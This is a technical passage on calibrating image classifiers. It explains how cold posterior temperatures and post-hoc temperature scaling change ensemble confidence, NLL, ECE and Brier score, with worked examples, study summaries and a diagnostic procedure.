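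### Cooling affects single networks and their average differently

A cold likelihood makes each sampled network assign its training labels probabilities closer to 1, and much of that confidence carries over to new images. But the classifier averages the networks' predictions, so its confidence also depends on how much they agree.

Suppose five sampled networks predict the probability that a new picture shows a cat.

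| | Probabilities of "cat" | Mean confidence of one network | Confidence of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Cold | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

At T = 1, each network gives one class 90% probability, but two favour "dog" and the others don't, so the averaged prediction is close to even. Cooling concentrates the samples on similar networks, which removes the disagreement. It raises the typical network's confidence by 0.04 and the averaged prediction's confidence by 0.36. The averaged prediction's confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of the individual networks.

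Whether cooling improves calibration depends on how often the averaged prediction is correct. If it is correct for 90 of 100 pictures like this one, it is underconfident by 0.32 at T = 1 and overconfident by 0.04 at the cold temperature. If it is correct for only 60, it is almost calibrated at T = 1 and overconfident by 0.34 at the cold temperature.

The extrapolation by Wenzel and colleagues to an infinitely large ensemble shows that having too few samples cannot explain the whole cold posterior effect, but it does not rule out excessive disagreement among the networks. If 60% of a million networks assign a class probability 0.9 and the others assign it 0.1, the average is still 0.58.

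### Post-hoc temperature scaling

Post-hoc temperature scaling divides a finished classifier's logits by the τ that gives the lowest held-out NLL. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.164 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Doubling τ raises the loss from 0.07 to 0.31 if the first class is the true one, and lowers it from 3.07 to 1.81 if the second is. The best τ balances these increases and decreases over the held-out pictures.

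Suppose there are ten such pictures, all with logits of 4, 1 and 0 in some order. The labelled class has the highest logit in seven pictures, the middle one in two and the lowest in one. The NLL is 1.066 at τ = 1 and 0.806 at τ = 2, and it reaches its minimum of 0.804 at τ = 2.2. At that temperature, the predicted probabilities are 0.705, 0.180 and 0.115, close to the observed frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

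Mattei and Loureiro prove that the held-out NLL is a convex function of 1/τ, so a simple search finds the minimum. They also show that, at the minimum, the observed NLL equals the average loss we would see if the classifier's probabilities were true. In the example, the unscaled probabilities imply an average loss of 0.27, but the actual loss is 1.07. The best τ is above 1 when the actual loss is higher than the implied loss, as it is here, and below 1 when it is lower. They also describe choosing τ so that the average confidence equals the accuracy, which gives τ = 2.24 in this example.

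Temperature scaling fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set. The NLL then keeps falling as τ goes to 0, and the fit makes every prediction certain. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 pictures, but almost no chance of making none on 1,000. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring τ to be at least 1 or adding a little regularisation to the fit.

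Scaling preserves the order of the classes within each picture, but it can change the order of the pictures by confidence. At τ = 1, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.909, and logits of 2, 0 and −20 give 0.881. At τ = 2, the confidences are 0.691 and 0.731. A system that passes its least confident cases to a person may therefore pass on different pictures after scaling.

### Why T can be below 1 when τ is above 1

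T sets how strongly the training labels influence the choice of weights, while τ adjusts the predictions for new pictures. The right confidence can differ between training pictures and new ones. Suppose 1% of the training labels in ten classes are wrong, and the network is right on 94% of new pictures. Its confidence on the training labels should then be about 0.99. For isolated pictures, the earlier formula gives T ≈ 0.001 at this confidence. On new pictures its average confidence should be 0.94, so if it is still 0.99, the network is overconfident by 0.05. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, τ = 1.37 lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.94.

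Raising T would also lower the confidence, but by giving the labels less weight, which can reduce accuracy, as it did for Ng and colleagues on augmented CIFAR-10. Scaling the logits afterwards does not reduce accuracy.

We therefore choose T first, sample the posterior, compute the held-out predictions, and then fit τ. Each T produces different logits, so a τ fitted at one temperature does not carry over to another. If we compare temperatures by NLL, it is better to fit τ at each candidate T first. Otherwise we may reject a cold temperature only because of overconfidence that τ would have removed. Guo and colleagues note that the held-out set used for tuning can also be used to fit τ, and with only one parameter to fit, the risk of overfitting is small.

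### Scaling before or after averaging

Scaling each network in an ensemble before averaging tends to leave the average underconfident, which scaling the average can correct. Suppose three networks make independent mistakes on a two-class task. Each is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.8, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their average prediction is right 89.6% of the time, but its mean confidence is only 0.704 because the networks disagree on 48% of the inputs.

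Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared scaling before and after averaging on eight tasks, using ensembles of three networks. When the test data resembled the training data, scaling after averaging gave a lower ECE on five of the eight tasks. When the test data came from a different source, such as another scanner or region, scaling each network before averaging was consistently better. A likely reason is that classifiers become overconfident on unfamiliar data, and the underconfidence caused by averaging offsets some of this. The networks were trained separately and had different designs, so they may disagree more than samples from a cold posterior.

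### How well current classifiers are calibrated

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent network designs with three older ones on ImageNet, using 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and found that the recent ones were more accurate but underconfident. The table shows one recent design and one older one.

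| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (recent) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Network design, pretraining on large collections and strong regularisation are all possible causes. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly smaller number, such as 0.955 for ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05. A network that learns this target exactly is underconfident on pictures that it classifies correctly 99% of the time.

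*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) shows how misleading ECE can be in this situation. Its label-smoothed networks sort brain scans into four classes. All the fitted values of τ lay between 0.58 and 0.68, so scaling sharpened the predictions. ECE on the test set fell in eight of nine runs, for example from 0.062 to 0.031 for one large transformer, but the Brier score and NLL stayed level or rose slightly. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation data used to fit τ, and the test data were harder, so the fitted τ made the test predictions too sharp.

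*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that networks for graph data, such as links between documents, are also frequently underconfident, so we cannot assume that τ will be above 1. Fitting τ on validation data works well when the new data resemble that data. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that fitting τ by NLL also tends to lower ECE, and that the improvement carries over to the test set.

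### When the data change

Temperature scaling is less reliable when the new data differ from the data used to fit τ. Hekler and colleagues tested this with 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew worse, the older networks became more overconfident. The recent networks also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell because they had started out underconfident. Scaling with a τ fitted on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset the loss of accuracy. For one recent network, EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

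When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on four medical image datasets, however, less accurate networks again tended to have a higher ECE, even among the recent designs. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, not from the design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models pretrained on geospatial data and reports that under shift, scaling lowered ECE, NLL and the Brier score for some models and raised all three for others.

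Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models to find calibration methods that hold up under realistic shifts. For single networks, the most reliable method was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit τ. The number of photographs added was about 10% of the size of the original validation set. This lowered the calibration error on shifted data but often raised it on familiar data. It did not help ensembles and often made them worse. Under shift, ensembles were better calibrated than their members with every scaling method tested. The study left out Bayesian networks, so it does not show whether samples from a tempered posterior would bring the same benefit as an ensemble.

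### When annotators disagree

Temperature scaling usually treats each held-out label as certain. Suppose that for every held-out picture, 60% of people say "cat" and 40% say "dog", and that the classifier's logits are 1 and 0, giving "cat" a probability of 0.731. If the dataset records only the majority answer, every label is "cat", and the best τ goes to 0. If it records the 60/40 split, the right probability for "cat" is 0.6, and the best τ is 2.5. Majority labels hide disagreement in the held-out set, as curation does in the training set.

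Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared fitting τ to single labels with fitting it to the full distribution of human answers. The datasets were CIFAR-10H, which contains images, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge how each pair of sentences relates. Fitting to the human answers gave a larger τ in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and between 2.2 and 3.5 for text. It also improved the Brier score against those answers by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on text.

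The text results probably overstate how much majority labels harm calibration. Dogah fitted the better τ on one half of the human-labelled test set and evaluated it on the other half, while the ordinary τ came from a separate validation set. For one text model, the better τ also cut the ECE against single labels from 0.241 to 0.041. Disagreement among annotators alone would not produce such a large gain, so part of it probably reflects a difference between the validation and test examples. The image results suggest that the harm is small on a carefully curated dataset.

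If each example has answers from several annotators, they can be used to correct a model's calibration without retraining it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) fits the correction to the distribution of those answers, using stored logits.

### Calibration of tempered posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved the Brier score and ECE as well as accuracy and NLL, for both their image classifier and their film review classifier. However, accuracy can improve without better probabilities. When they removed data augmentation and batch normalisation from the image classifier, its accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.0193, but the NLL was practically the same, at 0.392 and 0.393.

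Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, found a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets and used the Laplace approximation to place a Gaussian around each network's trained weights. They then averaged the predictions of 100 sets of weights drawn from that Gaussian at many temperatures. They set the prior's variance from the data and used no data augmentation in the main experiments.

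- **Accuracy** was almost always best at the coldest temperatures, where the Gaussian shrinks to the trained network itself. Averaging brought no gain.
- **NLL** was best at a cold temperature on some datasets, a warm one on others, and T = 1 on others still.
- **ECE** improved at some temperatures, but except on FashionMNIST, the improvement came with lower accuracy.

The pattern was similar with data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These experiments miss a main source of the gains from averaging, because a Gaussian around one trained network cannot capture the different solutions that separate training runs find. We can also avoid the trade-off with post-hoc scaling, by keeping the cold temperature that gives the best accuracy and lowering the confidence with τ.

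Pitas and Arbel explain the need for a temperature with PAC-Bayes bounds, which put a ceiling on the average test loss of networks drawn from any distribution q over the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + [ KL(q ‖ prior) + log(1/δ) + Ψ(λ) ] / (λn)

Here λ is 1/T, n is the number of examples, and Ψ(λ) accounts for the difference between training and test loss under the prior. For a fixed λ, the q that minimises the right-hand side is the likelihood-tempered posterior at T = 1/λ. The bound holds for every positive λ fixed in advance, and it does not imply that λ = 1 is the best choice.

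A simplified case shows how the best λ depends on how much the loss varies from picture to picture. Suppose KL is 5,000, n is 50,000 and δ is 0.05, and that the loss has a standard deviation of s across pictures, with Ψ(λ) below λ²ns²/2. The terms after the training loss then add up to about 0.1/λ + λs²/2. This sum is smallest at λ = 0.45 (T = 2.2) for s = 1, and at λ = 4.5 (T = 0.22) for s = 0.1. The calculation holds q fixed, although in practice q changes with λ. The argument explains why Bayes' rule at T = 1 need not give the lowest test loss, but it does not imply that the best temperature will be cold. Pitas and Arbel acknowledge that such bounds are more often loose than tight.

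Pitas and Arbel also dispute the view of Aitchison and of Kapoor and colleagues that a temperature corrects a wrong assumption about label noise. If it did only that, the same temperature should work equally well for every network trained on the same data. They fitted a Gaussian to each of ten trained networks with similar training and test errors, keeping the prior and the data the same. At some temperatures, the test errors of the resulting posteriors differed widely, which they attribute to differences in how sharply the loss curves around each trained network.

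This is good evidence that the best temperature depends on the approximation. It is weaker evidence against the noise explanation, because an exact posterior does not depend on where training ended, so the differences could come entirely from the Laplace approximation. A single temperature could also correct both the approximation and the noise assumption.

In their November 2026 comparison of seven inference methods, Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of measure mattered most for the Laplace approximation, which did well on NLL but considerably worse on ECE on all three datasets. The groups of repelling networks did well on every measure.

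An underconfident classifier can have a good NLL and a poor ECE. Suppose three two-class classifiers are each right 95% of the time, and each has a confidence that doesn't vary between inputs.

| Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| 0.995 | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.099 |

The underconfident classifier has a lower NLL than the overconfident one, because NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily, but its ECE and Brier score are higher. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether this explains their result, though they attribute a spike in the Laplace method's NLL to tuning by validation accuracy.

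### A procedure

1. Set aside data for choosing T and fitting τ, and a separate test set that plays no part in either. If the classifier will meet different data in use, collect a second test set from there.
2. Sample the posterior at several temperatures, including T = 1. Train an ordinary network as a baseline and fit a τ for it as well.
3. At each T, record the accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE of the averaged prediction, before and after fitting τ. Report the number and type of bins for the ECE.
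4. Record the average confidence minus the accuracy, which shows the direction of the error, as ECE does not. With 5,000 pictures and 94% accuracy, the accuracy has a standard error of 0.003, so a difference below about 0.007 may be chance.
5. Record the average confidence of single networks on the training labels and on held-out pictures, and compare the latter with the confidence of the averaged prediction. The gap between them measures disagreement.
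6. Choose T by accuracy or by NLL after scaling, whichever matters more for the use, and evaluate on the test set once.

Several patterns help to diagnose the temperature.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability on the training labels, averaged confidence below accuracy, and accuracy and NLL both improving as T falls | T is too warm | Lower T |
| Single networks confident, averaged prediction underconfident | The networks disagree | Compare a lower T with τ below 1 |
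| Accuracy best at a cold T, confidence above accuracy | T is suitable, but the predictions are too sharp | Keep T and fit τ above 1 |
| Networks nearly identical, accuracy no longer improving, NLL rising as T falls even after scaling | T is too cold | Raise T |
| ECE improving while accuracy and NLL get worse | The predictions are becoming less informative | Disregard the gain in ECE |

Underconfidence alone does not prove that T is too warm, since label smoothing and averaging also cause it. If calibration is good on the validation data but poor on data from where the model is used, the remedy is to fit τ on labelled examples from there, because no choice of T or τ on the validation data can account for the change.
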